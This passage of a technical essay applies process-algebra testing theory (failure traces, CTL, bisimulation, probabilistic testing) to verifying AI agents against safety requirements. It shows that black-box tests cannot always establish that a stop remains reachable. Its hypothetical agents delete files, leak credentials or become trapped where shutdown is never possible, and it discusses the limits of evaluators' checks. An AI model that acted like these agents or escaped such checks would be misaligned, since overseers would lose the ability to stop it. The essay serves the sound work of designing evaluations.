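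These clauses are exact for systems without internal actions, such as the coffee machines. For other systems, the θ clause must also require a stable state, and the clause for `a;t` must allow internal steps before `a`.

For a finite test over finitely many actions, the translation terminates and produces a finite formula containing only EX and the connectives "and", "or" and "not". The formula does not need F, G or U because a finite test covers only a fixed number of visible actions.

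### Running the tests by hand

To tell the machines apart, Bruda and colleagues give the test

`coin;(coffee;pass □ θ;bang;coffee;pass)`

The customer pays and tries to get coffee. If there is none, the customer bangs on the machine and tries again. Changing the first `pass` to `stop` gives a second test:

`coin;(coffee;stop □ θ;bang;coffee;pass)`

Now a run succeeds only if the machine first refuses coffee and then, after a bang, serves it. Each machine can be in one of two states after the coin, so each test has two possible runs on each machine.

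| Machine and drink ready after the coin | Published test | Changed test |
|---|---|---|
| M1, tea | θ, *bang*, *coffee*, success | θ, *bang*, *coffee*, success |
| M1, coffee | *coffee*, success | *coffee*, no success |
| M2, tea | θ, *bang*, stuck, no success | θ, *bang*, stuck, no success |
| M2, coffee | *coffee*, success | *coffee*, no success |

Both machines *may* pass the published test, since each has a successful run when coffee is ready. The test separates them only if every run has to succeed, because M2 also has an unsuccessful run and M1 does not. The outcome sets are Obs(M1, t) = {⊤} and Obs(M2, t) = {⊤, ⊥}. The changed test separates them by *may* passing, since M1 has one successful run and one unsuccessful run, while M2 has no successful run.

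The formulas agree with this. The published test translates to

*coin* ∧ EX(*coffee* ∨ (¬*coffee* ∧ *bang* ∧ EX *coffee*))

which is true of both machines, because in each of them some step after the coin leads to a state where coffee is available. In the changed test, the branch `coffee;stop` becomes *coffee* ∧ EX ⊥, which is never true, so only the other branch remains:

*coin* ∧ EX(¬*coffee* ∧ *bang* ∧ EX *coffee*)

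The formula is true of M1 because coffee is unavailable in state u and banging there leads to coffee. In M2, the only state after the coin where coffee is unavailable has tea ready, and banging there leads only to more tea, so the formula is false of M2.

If an evaluator knows that a machine is either M1 or M2, one unsuccessful run of the published test proves that it is M2, and one successful run of the changed test proves that it is M1. Either proof requires a run in which tea is ready after the coin, so if coffee is ready every time, the evaluator cannot identify the machine with either test.

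Tretmans separates the machines with a test similar in structure to the published one, but compares the full record of each run. Only M1 can produce the record *coin* θ *bang* *coffee*. An evaluator who logs each run can therefore use the published test to distinguish the machines, even though *may* passing, which depends only on the verdict of success, does not distinguish them.

The changed test is what Bruda and colleagues call a sequential test, which checks for one failure trace. Its construction starts with `pass` and works backwards through the failure trace. Each visible action a adds `a;` to the front of the test so far. Each set of refused actions adds an offer of every action in the set, each followed by `stop`, and puts the test so far behind θ. The failure trace *coin* {*coffee*} *bang* *coffee* produces the changed test. A system may pass a sequential test if and only if it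 has the corresponding failure trace.

Langerak showed that for every failure-trace test there is a set of sequential tests such that a system may pass the original if and only if it may pass at least one test in the set. The published coffee test is equivalent in this sense to the set containing `coin;coffee;pass` and the changed test. M2 may pass the published test only because it may pass `coin;coffee;pass`, in which the customer never bangs on the machine.

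### Trying again after a refusal

The two machines have the same traces. Both can serve tea or coffee, either straight after the coin or after a bang. The trace *coin bang coffee* shows that a customer got coffee after banging, but not whether coffee was available before the bang.

As with the agents P and Q, recording one refusal at the end of a trace does not distinguish M1 from M2. After the coin, each machine may refuse coffee or may refuse tea, and the same is true after a bang. The observer can tell them apart only by continuing the test after a refusal. If M1 has just refused coffee, it can still serve coffee after a bang, but M2 cannot.

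Failure-trace testing, as van Glabbeek (2020) describes it in *Failure Trace Semantics for a Process Algebra with Time-outs*, differs from failures testing because the tester can carry on after the system has become idle by changing the set of allowed actions.

Like Gazda and Hierons, van Glabbeek considers failure traces the most that a realistic tester can observe. Finer equivalences need a tester who can copy the system or see a menu of all currently available actions. Some real systems do display such a menu, but van Glabbeek argues that the display is then part of the system's behaviour and that a model should include it.

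θ may look like an artificial addition to the testing language, but a waiting period can do the same job. Van Glabbeek extends an ordinary process language with a time-out, a step that marks the end of some activity of unspecified length. Without time-outs, the *may* tests of De Nicola and Hennessy can distinguish two systems only if the systems have different traces. With time-outs, such tests can distinguish any two systems with different failure traces. The customer in the coffee example needs nothing more than this: allow only coffee, wait for a while, and then bang.

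### From a formula to a test

The reverse translation builds a test from the parts of a formula. The always-true formula becomes `pass`, the always-false one becomes `stop`, and an action name a becomes `a;pass`. Suppose t is the test for formula f and u is the test for formula g.

For EX f, the test offers every action and, after whichever one occurs, continues as t, the test for f. If the actions are a1, …, an, the test is `a1;t □ … □ an;t`. For example, the test for EX *coffee* performs any one action with the machine and then tries to get coffee.

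For EF f, the test has to allow any number of steps before it checks f, so it contains a loop. Bruda and Zhang define it as a test t′ that makes an internal choice either to continue as t or to offer every action and then start again as t′. For the file agent and EF *delete*, in one successful run the test goes round the loop once, while the agent reads a file, and then offers only *delete*. If the agent is in s2, it moves internally to s4 and deletes the file. In another run, the test goes round the loop forever while the agent reads and writes the same file. The agent still meets the requirement despite this endless run, because it only has to be able to pass.

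EG f requires f to hold now and at every later state on some path. Bruda and Zhang unfold it into "f now, f again after some next step, f again after some step from there", and so on without end. The test for E[f U g] starts by checking f in the same way, then at some point switches to g by an internal step. It then checks g without end, because Bruda and Zhang's definition of "until" requires g to remain true.

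For the Boolean connectives, Bruda and Zhang give these constructions:

- *Negation.* To get a test for ¬f, remove success from every state of t where t would have succeeded. Then give every other state of t a branch `θ;pass`, so that a run succeeds if it gets stuck there. For the formula *coffee*, the test `coffee;pass` becomes `coffee;stop □ θ;pass`, which succeeds if no coffee is available.
- *Conjunction.* For f ∧ g, take the tests for f and the tests for g together, and require the system to be able to pass all of them.
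- *Disjunction.* For f ∨ g, use the fact that it is equivalent to ¬(¬f ∧ ¬g). Zhang's thesis instead offers a choice between the two tests, `t □ u`.

Bruda and colleagues give their own versions for single tests, so that the conjunction of two tests is itself a single test. They construct tests for EX, EF, EG and E[f U g], and CTL's other operators follow from these by negation. For example, AG ¬*leak* is equivalent to ¬EF *leak*. Most requirements that an agent never do something therefore depend on negating a test, but negation and some of the other constructions do not work when the system is nondeterministic.

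Bruda and colleagues acknowledge that the tests for EF, EG and E[f U g] can run forever. Bruda and Zhang had already identified tests with infinitely many states as the main challenge for their method. Zhang's thesis suggests looking for tests that an evaluator could apply in part, with some assurance of correctness at each stage but full correctness only in the limit.

### What an evaluator would gain

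Zhang's original motive was to check systems whose parts are specified in different ways. In a communication protocol, the programs at each end are algorithms, which engineers can describe as transition systems. The network between them may be a direct cable or something much more complex, and the engineers may know only some of its properties, which they can state as formulas. Checking each part by its own method does not show that the whole system works. If they could translate tests into formulas and formulas into tests, the engineers could express every part in the same form and check the whole system at once.

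AI agents have a similar division. The software that passes tool calls to the file system may have a precise specification as a transition system. The evaluator has only requirements for the language model, such as A[¬*delete* W *approved*].

The tests-to-formulas half of the theorem would help an evaluator who already has a set of tests. Each finite test would have a formula expressing exactly what a successful run has established, which the evaluator could compare with the requirement. A model checker could also evaluate the formula on a model of the agent before anyone ran the test on the agent.

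For certification, the evaluator needs the half of the equivalence that turns formulas into tests. The evaluator would write the requirement in CTL, and the translation would produce a test that an agent may pass if and only if it meets the requirement. The evaluator would not have to guess which situations to try, or argue separately that the tests cover the requirement, because the theorem would guarantee that the test decides it.

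## Why the equivalence fails in the direction certification needs

The theorem cannot give that guarantee. For most safety requirements, there is no failure-trace test that a system can pass if and only if it meets the requirement. For others, including the requirement that a stop always remain reachable, no collection of tests is enough, even if the evaluator requires every run to succeed. Four examples small enough to check by hand prove this. Nobody appears to have published a correction or rebuttal of the theorem.

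### Extra behaviour never makes a test harder to pass

All four examples depend on one fact about *may* passing. If every failure trace of a system p is also a failure trace of a system q, then q may pass every test that p may pass.

This holds because any successful run of p with a test yields a failure trace of p. The trace lists the visible actions in order and, wherever θ occurred, the set of actions the test was offering. Since this is a failure trace of p, q has it too. System q can therefore perform the same actions and refuse the same offers at the same points, so the test can also succeed with q.

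Bruda and colleagues state this fact as their Proposition 1, but with failures in place of failure traces, because they take the two to be equivalent. The coffee machines show that the two are not equivalent. Van Glabbeek proved that, in a language with time-outs, two systems with the same failures can behave differently once an engineer builds them into a larger system, whereas two systems with the same failure traces cannot.

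Proposition 1 is correct once failure traces are restored, but it then contradicts the main theorem. Suppose that every CTL formula had a test, and let q have all the failure traces of p and at least one more. If a formula f is true of p, then p may pass the test for f, so q may pass it too, and f is true of q. If f is false of p, then ¬f is true of p, so by the same argument ¬f is true of q, and f is false of q. Therefore p and q satisfy exactly the same CTL formulas.

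By the other half of the theorem, every test has a corresponding formula, so the tests that p may pass are exactly those that q may pass. System q may pass the sequential test for the extra failure trace, so p may pass it too, and p has that failure trace after all. If the theorem were true, no system could have all the failure traces of another and some more. Adding a new branch to almost any system gives a counterexample.

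### Negation

Let p = a·c and q = a·b + a·c. The second branch of q is a copy of p, and both systems can perform only a at the start, so every failure trace of p is a failure trace of q.

The formula AX ¬b requires b to be unavailable after any first step. It is true of p but false of q, because a may lead q to a state where b is available. If the formula had a test, p could pass it, and so could q, even though q violates the formula. So the formula has no test. On the larger Kripke structure, where each action takes two moves, the formula becomes ¬EX EX EX b and the argument is the same.

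The published construction for negation fails on this example. AX ¬b is equivalent to ¬EX b, and if the only actions are a, b and c, the test for EX b is

`a;b;pass □ b;b;pass □ c;b;pass`

Both systems begin with a, so only the first branch matters. Negating the test turns that branch into

`a;(b;stop □ θ;pass)`

One run of q performs a, reaches the state where only c is available, refuses b and succeeds. So q may pass the test for EX b and also the test for ¬EX b.

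The construction swaps successful and unsuccessful runs, as intended. But ¬f should be true when no run of the test for f succeeds, whereas a system may pass the negated test when some run of the original is unsuccessful. These conditions coincide only if all runs of the test on a given system have the same result.

For an agent, let a be *read*, b be *delete* and c be *write*. Agent p reads a file and then writes to it. Agent q reads a file and then either writes to it or deletes it. The requirement is that the agent can never delete a file straight after reading it. Agent p meets this requirement and q breaks it, but q can do whatever p does to pass a test, by writing after it reads. The same reasoning applies to AG ¬*leak*, to A[¬*delete* W *approved*] and to any other requirement that an agent can break by gaining a new branch while keeping its old ones.

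The evaluator can solve this problem by requiring every run to succeed. Agent p must pass `a;(b;stop □ θ;pass)`. Agent q fails this requirement because in one run it performs b and the test stops without success.

### Conjunction

The negation example relies on nondeterminism, since a can lead from q to two different states. But the theorem also fails for deterministic systems, in which the visible actions so far always determine the current state.

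Consider three deterministic systems:

- r = a + c
- r1 = a·b + c
- r2 = a + c·d

The formula AX(¬b ∧ ¬d) requires both b and d to be unavailable after every first step. It is true of r, which can do nothing after its first step. It is false of r1, where b is available after a, and of r2, where d is available after c.

Every failure trace of r belongs to r1 or to r2. A failure trace of r contains at most one visible action. If that action is c, r1 has the same failure trace, because r1 has the same actions available as r at the start and after c. If it is a, r2 has the same failure trace. If the trace contains no visible action, both r1 and r2 have it.

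Suppose the formula had a test. System r could pass it, and the successful run would give one failure trace of r. Either r1 or r2 would also have that failure trace, so that system could pass the test too, although both r1 and r2 violate the formula.

The requirement covers two branches, but a run follows only one. Let the actions a, b, c and d be *read*, *delete*, *write* and *leak*. Agent r reads or writes a file and then finishes. Agent r1 can delete after reading, and agent r2 can leak a credential after writing. A run in which the agent reads a file and then does nothing harmful does not show what it would have done after writing.

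Two separate tests distinguish r from both r1 and r2, as long as the evaluator combines the results. The first test is `a;(b;stop □ d;stop □ θ;pass)`, and the second is the same with c in place of a. System r may pass both, r1 may pass only the second, and r2 may pass only the first. Bruda and Zhang handled conjunction this way. The later step by Bruda and colleagues, from a set of tests to a single test, fails here.

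A single test also works if every run has to succeed. Joining the two tests with □ gives a test that r passes on every run. Each of the other systems has a run in which it performs the forbidden action and the test stops without succeeding.

### Nested choice

In the first two examples, a different pass criterion or a second test was enough. Neither helps with the next pair, which comes from van Glabbeek:

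a·(b·c + b·d) and a·b·c + a·b·d

These are the two agents from the discussion of ready simulation, with letters in place of *read*, *write*, *stop* and *delete*. The first chooses between c and d when it performs b, and the second makes that choice when it performs a.

The longer version of van Glabbeek's survey gives a way to prove that two systems have the same failure traces without listing them all. It is enough to show that every path of each system has a matching path in the other, with the same actions and, at each point, no additional actions available. This works because a state with no additional actions available can refuse everything that the state it is matched with can refuse. If neither system has an endless path, only the complete paths need to be checked.

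Each of the two systems has two complete paths, and the available actions along them are as follows.

| Path | At the start | After a | After b | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | a | b | c | none |
| a b d | a | b | d | none |

The table is the same for both systems, so they have the same failure traces. But the formula EX(EX c ∧ EX d) is true only of the first. After a, that system is in a state from which one step leads to c and another to d, and the second system has no such state.

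Requiring every run to succeed does not help distinguish the two systems, because an unsuccessful run also corresponds to a failure trace. If the run gets stuck, its failure trace ends with the set of actions the system refused. The two systems therefore have the same possible outcomes in every test, so combining results from many tests does not help either.

An evaluator might need to know when an agent chooses between stopping and deleting, in order to place a check before that choice. No failure-trace test can determine when the choice happens, but copying the agent's state mid-run can.

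The formula EX(EX c ∧ EX d) contains no negation and asks only whether a certain state is possible, so the theorem fails for some existential claims too. Another of van Glabbeek's pairs makes the same point with less nesting:

a·b + a·c and a·b + a·(b + c) + a·c

The second system's extra branch leads to a state where both b and c are available. A path through that state has at least as many actions available as the corresponding path in the first system, so it adds no failure traces. But EX(b ∧ c) holds only in the second system.

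Suppose b is *approve* and c is *stop*. The first agent accepts approval on some occasions and a stop on others, but never both at once. The second sometimes lets the user choose between the two. An evaluator who allows both actions sees only the one that occurs. If the evaluator allows only one and the agent refuses it, they know that the agent is not in the state that offers both.

### Two agents and a stop button

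The last example concerns the shutdown requirement AG EF *stop*. Agent G has two states, and agent H has the same states and steps plus one more possible outcome of *work*.

| State | Steps in G | Steps in H |
|---|---|---|
| w, working | *work* to w, *work* to r | *work* to w, *work* to r, *work* to z |
| r, ready to stop | *stop* to w | *stop* to w |
| z, locked into working | not present | *work* to z |

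In both agents, *stop* ends the current job, and the agent then starts the next one. AG EF *stop* is true of G, because G can move from w to r in one step, and *stop* is available at r. It is false of H, because H can reach z, and no path from z leads to a stop.

The two agents have the same failure traces. Every path of G is also a path of H, so H has all the failure traces of G. Conversely, replacing every visit to z with a visit to w turns any path of H into a path of G, because *work* can lead from w back to w. The new path has the same refusals, because w and z each allow only *work*.

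Tests that run forever can't distinguish G from H either. Van Glabbeek proved that systems with the same failure traces also have the same infinite failure traces, provided that each sequence of actions can lead to only finitely many states. Both G and H satisfy this condition. An observer who watched G forever might see only *work*, as if the agent were H in state z.

Suppose an agent works through a long job in small steps and sometimes checks for a stop message between them. In H, the software can delete the instruction to check when it shortens the conversation history, and the agent then never checks again. An evaluator offers *stop* after each of a thousand steps, and the agent refuses every time. H may have reached z, but G may also have returned to w a thousand times, since the model doesn't limit how often it can do so. If the agent does stop, the evaluator learns that it was not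 in z at that point, but not whether z exists. To learn more, the evaluator would need an assumption about how often G reaches r.

The stronger requirement suggested earlier is that *stop* be available whenever the agent comes to rest during a session. Both agents fail it because both refuse {*stop*} in w. An evaluator who adopts it has to reject G, even though G meets the original requirement. The developer of G could then make *stop* available in w too.

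### Why a better construction would not help

One might suspect that Bruda and colleagues simply chose the wrong constructions and that cleverer ones would succeed. A theorem by Browne, Clarke and Grumberg (1988) rules this out. It concerns a form of bisimulation for Kripke structures, which they define in stages:

- Two states are equivalent at stage 0 if the same propositions are true in both.
- They are equivalent at stage n + 1 if the same propositions are true in both and each can match every step of the other with a step to a state that is equivalent at stage n.
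- They are equivalent if they are equivalent at every stage.

Browne and colleagues proved that two finite Kripke structures satisfy the same CTL formulas if and only if their initial states are equivalent in this sense. They also proved that every finite structure has a single CTL formula that is true of exactly that structure and its equivalents.

To build this formula, they first describe each state by the tree of labels that unfolds from it, to a depth at which inequivalent states look different. The formula then requires every state of each kind to have the right kinds of successor. For G, the labels of the states themselves are enough. Let W stand for *work* ∧ ¬*stop* and R for *stop* ∧ ¬*work*. The formula for G is

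W ∧ AG(W → (EX W ∧ EX R ∧ AX(W ∨ R))) ∧ AG(R → (EX W ∧ AX W))

The first part requires the agent to start in a working state. The second requires every working state to have both kinds of successor and no others. The third requires every state that is ready to stop to lead back to work. Agent H violates the second part, because W is true in z but EX R is false there.

Every finite system G has a CTL formula that separates it from every system not bisimilar to it. If every CTL formula had a failure-trace test, the test for this formula would separate G from the same systems, and failure-trace equivalence would be as fine as bisimulation on finite systems. But van Glabbeek proved that it is strictly coarser, so no translation into failure-trace tests can work for all of CTL.

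Removing the operator X, which counts internal steps that an evaluator cannot see, does not help either, because AG EF *stop* separates G from H and contains no X. Browne and colleagues proved a similar theorem for CTL without X, using an equivalence that ignores how many times in a row a state repeats.

### Refusals and dead ends in the conversion

The other half of the theorem, which converts tests to formulas, is much sounder. Its main weakness is the compact conversion, which splits each state into copies labelled with only some of the available actions. A refusal depends on all the actions available in a state, but a copy's label can leave some of them out.

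Consider this test for the coffee machine M1:

`coin;(bang;stop □ θ;tea;pass)`

A run succeeds only if the machine refuses *bang* after the coin and then serves tea. M1 always accepts *bang* after the coin, so no run can succeed. The test translates to

*coin* ∧ EX(¬*bang* ∧ *tea* ∧ EX ⊤)

A step in a Kripke structure leads to a single state, which in the compact conversion is a single copy. When tea is ready, one copy has only *tea* in its label, so ¬*bang* and *tea* are both true there. The formula is therefore true of M1, although M1 cannot pass the test.

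Evaluating formulas on all the copies together removes this error but brings back the earlier one, in which the customer seems able to take the tea and then a coffee. The larger structure avoids both errors. There the formula becomes EX(*coin* ∧ EX(¬EX *bang* ∧ EX *tea*)). It is false of M1 because the state with tea ready leads in one step to the inserted state for *bang*.

Dead ends also cause trouble, because the compact conversion gives a state with no available actions a step back to itself. *Computation Tree Logic with Deadlock Detection* (van Glabbeek, Luttik and Trčka, 2009) studies a widely used treatment of dead ends that has the same effect, for CTL without X. Under this treatment, a dead state and a state that only repeats itself forever satisfy the same formulas. But two systems that differ only in whether they stop or repeat forever can behave differently when they run in parallel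 with a third.

A test is such a third system. The test `θ;pass` succeeds with a dead state but not with a state that takes internal steps for ever, where θ can never occur. A formula that treats the two states alike cannot match this test. Van Glabbeek and colleagues propose, as one remedy, adding a new state with its own label for deadlock and a step to it from every dead state. One can also assume, as Gazda and Hierons do, that systems have no endless internal loops.

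### The correspondence that does hold

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to describe steps directly and not convert the system at all. Van Glabbeek and colleagues point to work by De Nicola and Vaandrager, who defined a version of CTL*, a more expressive relative of CTL, for systems with labels on their steps. Failure-trace tests need much less. van Glabbeek gives a small language with three kinds of formula:

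- ⊤ is true of every state.
- aφ is true of a state that can perform the action a and reach a state where φ is true.
- ref(X)φ, in a slightly simplified notation, is true of a state that refuses every action in the set X and where φ is true.

The language has no conjunction or disjunction, and refusals are its only form of negation. Each formula describes one failure trace. For example, *coin* ref({*coffee*}) *bang* *coffee* ⊤ describes the failure trace that the changed coffee test checks. CTL allows negation and conjunction anywhere, and all four counterexamples depend on this.

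For finite tests over a finite set of actions, and systems without endless internal loops, the correct correspondence is that a system *may* pass a test if and only if it has at least one failure trace from a certain finite list. It *must* pass the test if and only if it has none of the failure traces on another finite list.

The first part follows from Langerak's result that every failure-trace test is equivalent to a set of sequential tests. The formula for the test joins the descriptions of the corresponding failure traces with "or". Conversely, an internal choice among the sequential tests for a list of failure traces, `i;t1 □ i;t2 □ …`, combines them into a single test. A system may pass this test if it may pass any one of the sequential tests.

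For the second part, the list contains the failure traces of all the ways in which a run can end without success. The formula requires the system to have none of them. To go from a forbidden failure trace to a test, let the run succeed as soon as the system departs from that failure trace, and let it end without success if the system completes it. For the trace *read delete*, this gives

`read;(delete;stop □ θ;pass) □ θ;pass`

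An agent must pass this test if and only if it can never read a file first and delete one straight afterwards. For a longer list, an internal choice again combines the separate tests, because an agent must pass the combination only if it must pass each test.

An evaluator can use *may* passing to confirm existential claims and to refute universal ones. For example, the evaluator can refute AG ¬*leak* with a test that counts a leak as success. *Must* passing can express universal claims, such as that no leak is possible within the first ten visible actions. One unsuccessful run refutes such a claim, but confirming it requires knowing the result of every possible run.

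The CTL operators F and G set no limit on the number of steps, so testing them takes either endless tests or infinitely many finite ones. This is an obstacle in practice, but we can still read EF *done* as saying that at least one of infinitely many tests can succeed, and AG ¬*leak* as saying that an agent must pass every test in an infinite set. We can't read AG EF *stop* this way, because the agents G and H have the same possible outcomes in every test.

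### Deterministic agents and test suites

Much more of the original claim holds for deterministic systems if the evaluator combines the results of separate tests. Van Glabbeek notes that all the equivalences in the range coincide for such systems, as David Park first observed. Two deterministic systems with the same traces are bisimilar, so they satisfy the same CTL formulas. Pairs like G and H, or the two systems with nested choices, therefore cannot arise among deterministic systems.

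For a deterministic system, the truth of a formula whose only temporal operator is X depends on which actions are available after each of finitely many traces. The evaluator can check this one trace at a time. For example, `a;b;pass` shows whether b is available after a. The system is deterministic, so every run of this test has the same result, and one unsuccessful run shows that b is unavailable. The evaluator then combines the results using "and", "or" and "not" to reach a verdict on the formula.

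For formulas with F or G, a finite number of tests is still not enough in general without a further assumption, such as a limit on the number of states. Also, an agent whose language model generates text partly at random is usually not deterministic.

Bruda and colleagues emphasise test suites, which an evaluator can apply in part. This is a good answer to the complaint that their tests may never end, because part of a suite can be enough to refute AG ¬*leak*. If the agent is deterministic, each test that ends without a leak also rules out a leak along a particular sequence of actions.

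Running only part of a test suite does not restore the equivalence. Every test in the suite has the same possible outcomes for agents G and H, so an evaluator could not tell them apart even with unlimited time to run the complete suite.

Zhang originally aimed to check systems whose parts are specified in different ways, and this is still possible in one direction. Engineers can translate finite tests for a component into formulas about its steps, but they cannot in general replace a logical requirement with tests.

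## Repeating runs and copying the agent's state

A tester who can only block actions and wait cannot find out when an agent commits to a choice, or whether a stop always remains reachable. Evaluators of AI agents can usually also restart the agent as often as their budget allows, and many can save its state partway through a task and run it from that point several times.

### What each power reveals

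Van Glabbeek classifies equivalences by the equipment an observer needs to detect a difference.

| What the evaluator can do | Equivalence reached |
|---|---|
| Watch the visible actions | Trace |
| Block actions, and end the run at the first refusal | Failures |
| Block actions, and carry on after a refusal | Failure-trace |
| Copy the agent mid-run, without seeing refusals | Simulation |
| Copy the agent mid-run and see refusals | Ready simulation |
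| Do all this and be sure of having seen every branch | Bisimulation |

Simulation equivalence is like ready simulation equivalence, except that paired states need not have the same actions available. An undo button gives the observer the same power as copying. The machine stores every state it passes through, and each press takes it back one state, so the observer can try continuations one after another instead of running them side by side.

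Restarting has no row of its own because the definitions already assume it. Trace equivalence compares the sets of all traces, which nobody could collect from a single run. Restarts add information only when the agent's choices have probabilities, because repeated runs then show frequencies. In *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Processes*, Cheung, Stoelinga and Vaandrager (2007) studied an observer who applies statistical tests to many runs. They proved that this observer can distinguish two systems exactly when the systems differ in their trace distributions, which give the probabilities of the traces.

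An evaluator who can also block actions can estimate the probability of each failure trace. *On the Discriminating Power of Testing Equivalences for Reactive Probabilistic Systems* (Bernardo, Sangiorgi and Vignudelli, 2014) compares equivalences for systems in which the current state and the chosen action together determine the probabilities of the next state. For these systems most of the usual equivalences coincide, leaving four levels: traces, failures, failure traces and bisimulation. Simulation and bisimulation are the same here, so an observer who knows the probabilities no longer needs a separate guarantee of having seen every branch. But some systems that bisimulation distinguishes still have the same failure-trace probabilities.

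### A snapshot before the choice

The undecided agent, *read*·(*write*·*stop* + *write*·*delete*), chooses between stopping and deleting at *write*. The committed agent, *read*·*write*·*stop* + *read*·*write*·*delete*, makes that choice at *read*. If each chooses with even odds, both stop in half of their runs and delete in the other half, and they refuse the same actions with the same frequencies. An evaluator therefore could not tell them apart by running them from the start, even a million times.

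A snapshot can distinguish the two agents only if the evaluator takes it between *read* and *write*. If the evaluator copies either agent before *read*, one copy may stop and another delete. After *write*, the agent has already made its choice, so all the copies do the same thing. Ulidowski works through a similar pair in *Equivalences on Observable Processes*.

Suppose the evaluator runs k copies from that point. Copies of the committed agent always agree. Copies of the undecided agent all stop with probability (1/2)^k and all delete with the same probability, so they agree with probability 2^(1−k), or 1 in 512 for k = 10. A single disagreement therefore proves that the agent was undecided, but ten identical outcomes only make that unlikely.

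The second inference also depends on the odds. If the undecided agent deletes only one time in a hundred, ten copies agree about 90% of the time, so the evaluator learns very little from their agreement.

Bernardo and colleagues show that tests without copying can sometimes detect more than failure-trace probabilities. Their definition lets the test make choices and compares agents by the highest and lowest chances of success over all ways of making those choices. Consider a test that, after *read*, chooses between trying *write* then *stop* and trying *write* then *delete*. The best way of choosing succeeds every time with the committed agent, because the choice may depend on the agent's hidden state, but only half the time with the undecided agent. A black-box evaluator cannot see the hidden state and would have to guess, with a 50% chance of success on either agent. This result therefore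 does not remove the need for snapshots in practice.

### Bisimulation as a testing equivalence

Abramsky (1987), in *Observation Equivalence as a Testing Equivalence*, worked out which tests an observer needs to reach bisimulation. In Ulidowski's presentation, the main ways of building a test are these:

- Stop, with success or failure.
- Try an action. If it occurs, continue with another test, and if the system refuses it, stop with success or failure.
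- Copy the system, run a different test on each copy, and combine the verdicts with "and" or "or".
- Write ∃t, which succeeds if some run of t from the present state succeeds, or ∀t, which succeeds if every run does.

The last item provides the extra power. *May* and *must* passing also consider whether some run or every run succeeds, but only once, for the whole test. With ∃ and ∀, a test can check this in the middle of a run and then use the result. Abramsky proved that, for systems with finitely many actions, these tests distinguish two systems exactly when they are not observation equivalent. Observation equivalence is a form of bisimulation that ignores internal steps.

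One such test separates the agents G and H, which have identical failure traces although a stop always remains reachable only in G:

*work*; ∃(*stop*, or *work* then *stop*)

After one *work* step, G is either working or ready to stop. In both states, some run of the inner test succeeds, so G passes every time. H may be in the trap z, where no run of the inner test succeeds, so H sometimes fails.

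Copying alone would not separate G and H. G can imitate the trap by staying in its ordinary working state w, which makes the two agents ready simulation equivalent as well as failure-trace equivalent. However many copies the evaluator runs from z, copies of G in state w could behave the same way. The evaluator needs to know that no copy from z could ever stop, and it learns this from ∃.

Ulidowski argues that nobody can implement ∃ and ∀. He calls the tests ∃t and ∀t global, because they need the results of all possible runs partway through. Copying is a local experiment, because the tester makes finitely many copies, works on each separately and combines the results at the end. He proved that, under mild mathematical conditions, a tester who can already copy the system and observe refusals cannot distinguish any more systems by adding another local operation.

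Global tests are slightly more realistic for a language model. The random draw that selects each token (a word or part of a word) corresponds to the weather in Milner's thought experiment, and an evaluator who runs the model on their own computer can control this draw to force any continuation. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible sequences of ten tokens, far too many to try. An evaluator who uses the model's probabilities to decide which sequences matter is no longer doing a black-box test.

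### When no branch is too rare

In *Bisimulation through probabilistic testing* (1991), Larsen and Skou assume that every possible step has at least a known minimum probability, ε. An observer can then repeat an experiment until they are almost certain to have seen every branch. An evaluator who runs n copies from a snapshot misses any given branch with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. Without a minimum, no number of copies could rule out a rarer branch.

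Larsen and Skou's main results characterise probabilistic bisimulation by a logic and by a class of tests, according to *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues, 2005). Two states are probabilistically bisimilar if all states can be sorted into groups, with these two in the same group, so that states in the same group have equal chances of moving into each group. The 2005 paper simplifies the tests to finite trees of actions, where the tester copies the current state at each branching point. Two states are bisimilar exactly when they pass every such test with equal probability.

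*Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence* (Deng and Feng, 2017) gives an elementary proof for systems with finitely many states, and the proof also shows why copying helps. A test is either success, an action followed by another test, or a pair of tests on two copies. The chance of passing a pair is the product of the chances of passing each test. After *read*, for example, the test "one copy writes and stops, and another writes and deletes" succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 on the undecided agent and never on the committed one.

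More generally, suppose that an action leads to hidden state i with probability xi, and that a test succeeds from that state with probability ai. With one copy per run, the evaluator learns only the average, x1a1 + x2a2 + …. With m copies per run, the probability that they all succeed is x1a1^m + x2a2^m + …. Deng and Feng construct a test for which the nonzero values of ai are all different. The equations for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on then determine xi for the states where the test can succeed, and Deng and Feng repeat the argument for the remaining states. Copying therefore lets an evaluator work out how often the agent enters each kind of hidden state.

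Probabilistic bisimulation can make finer distinctions than a safety requirement needs. It separates an agent that asks permission in 50% of its sessions from one that asks in 60%, even though both can behave in the same ways. Van Glabbeek similarly notes that Larsen and Skou's observer can measure the probability of each branch and so detect more differences than ordinary bisimulation does.

### How long to wait for a stop

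Probabilities also help with G and H. Suppose each *work* step from the ordinary working state makes a stop available with probability 0.1 and, in H, leads into the trap with probability 0.001. The evaluator lets the agent work, accepts a stop whenever one becomes available, and starts the next cycle. If no stop becomes available in 100 *work* steps in a row, the evaluator concludes that the agent is trapped.

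G goes this long in any one cycle with probability 0.9^100, or about 3 times in 100,000, so the risk of wrongly rejecting G over 100 cycles is about 0.3%. In H, each cycle ends in the trap rather than in a stop with probability 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, so H is trapped within 100 cycles about 63% of the time. Extending the test to 500 cycles raises the chance that H is trapped to about 99% and the risk of wrongly rejecting G to about 1.3%.

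A long run can distinguish G from H without snapshots, because the trap eventually changes how often a stop becomes available. The undecided and committed agents, by contrast, have the same frequencies however long the evaluator watches. Snapshots still help the evaluator investigate a particular moment in a run of G or H. If an agent has just gone 50 steps without a stop, running ten copies for 20 steps each gives as much evidence about its present state as running one copy for 200, and the ten can run at the same time.

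Either way, the evaluator has to know that a healthy agent makes a stop available at least one time in ten. If it did so only one time in a thousand, G would go 100 steps without a stop in about 90% of cycles, so the absence of a stop would be almost no evidence of a fault.

For a language model, a useful minimum probability is hard to justify. Some systems discard the least likely tokens before each draw, which guarantees a minimum probability for each remaining token. But a tool call consists of many tokens. If each has a probability of at least 0.01, a particular 20-token call is only guaranteed a probability of 0.01^20, or 10^−40. The evaluator would need a separate argument that the dangerous calls are much more likely than that.

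### Monitoring several executions

Research on runtime monitoring shows what restarts can establish without probabilities. A monitor passively observes a system to try to determine whether it meets a requirement. In *If At First You Don't Succeed*, Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb ask which branching-time requirements a monitor can refute by collecting traces from several runs.

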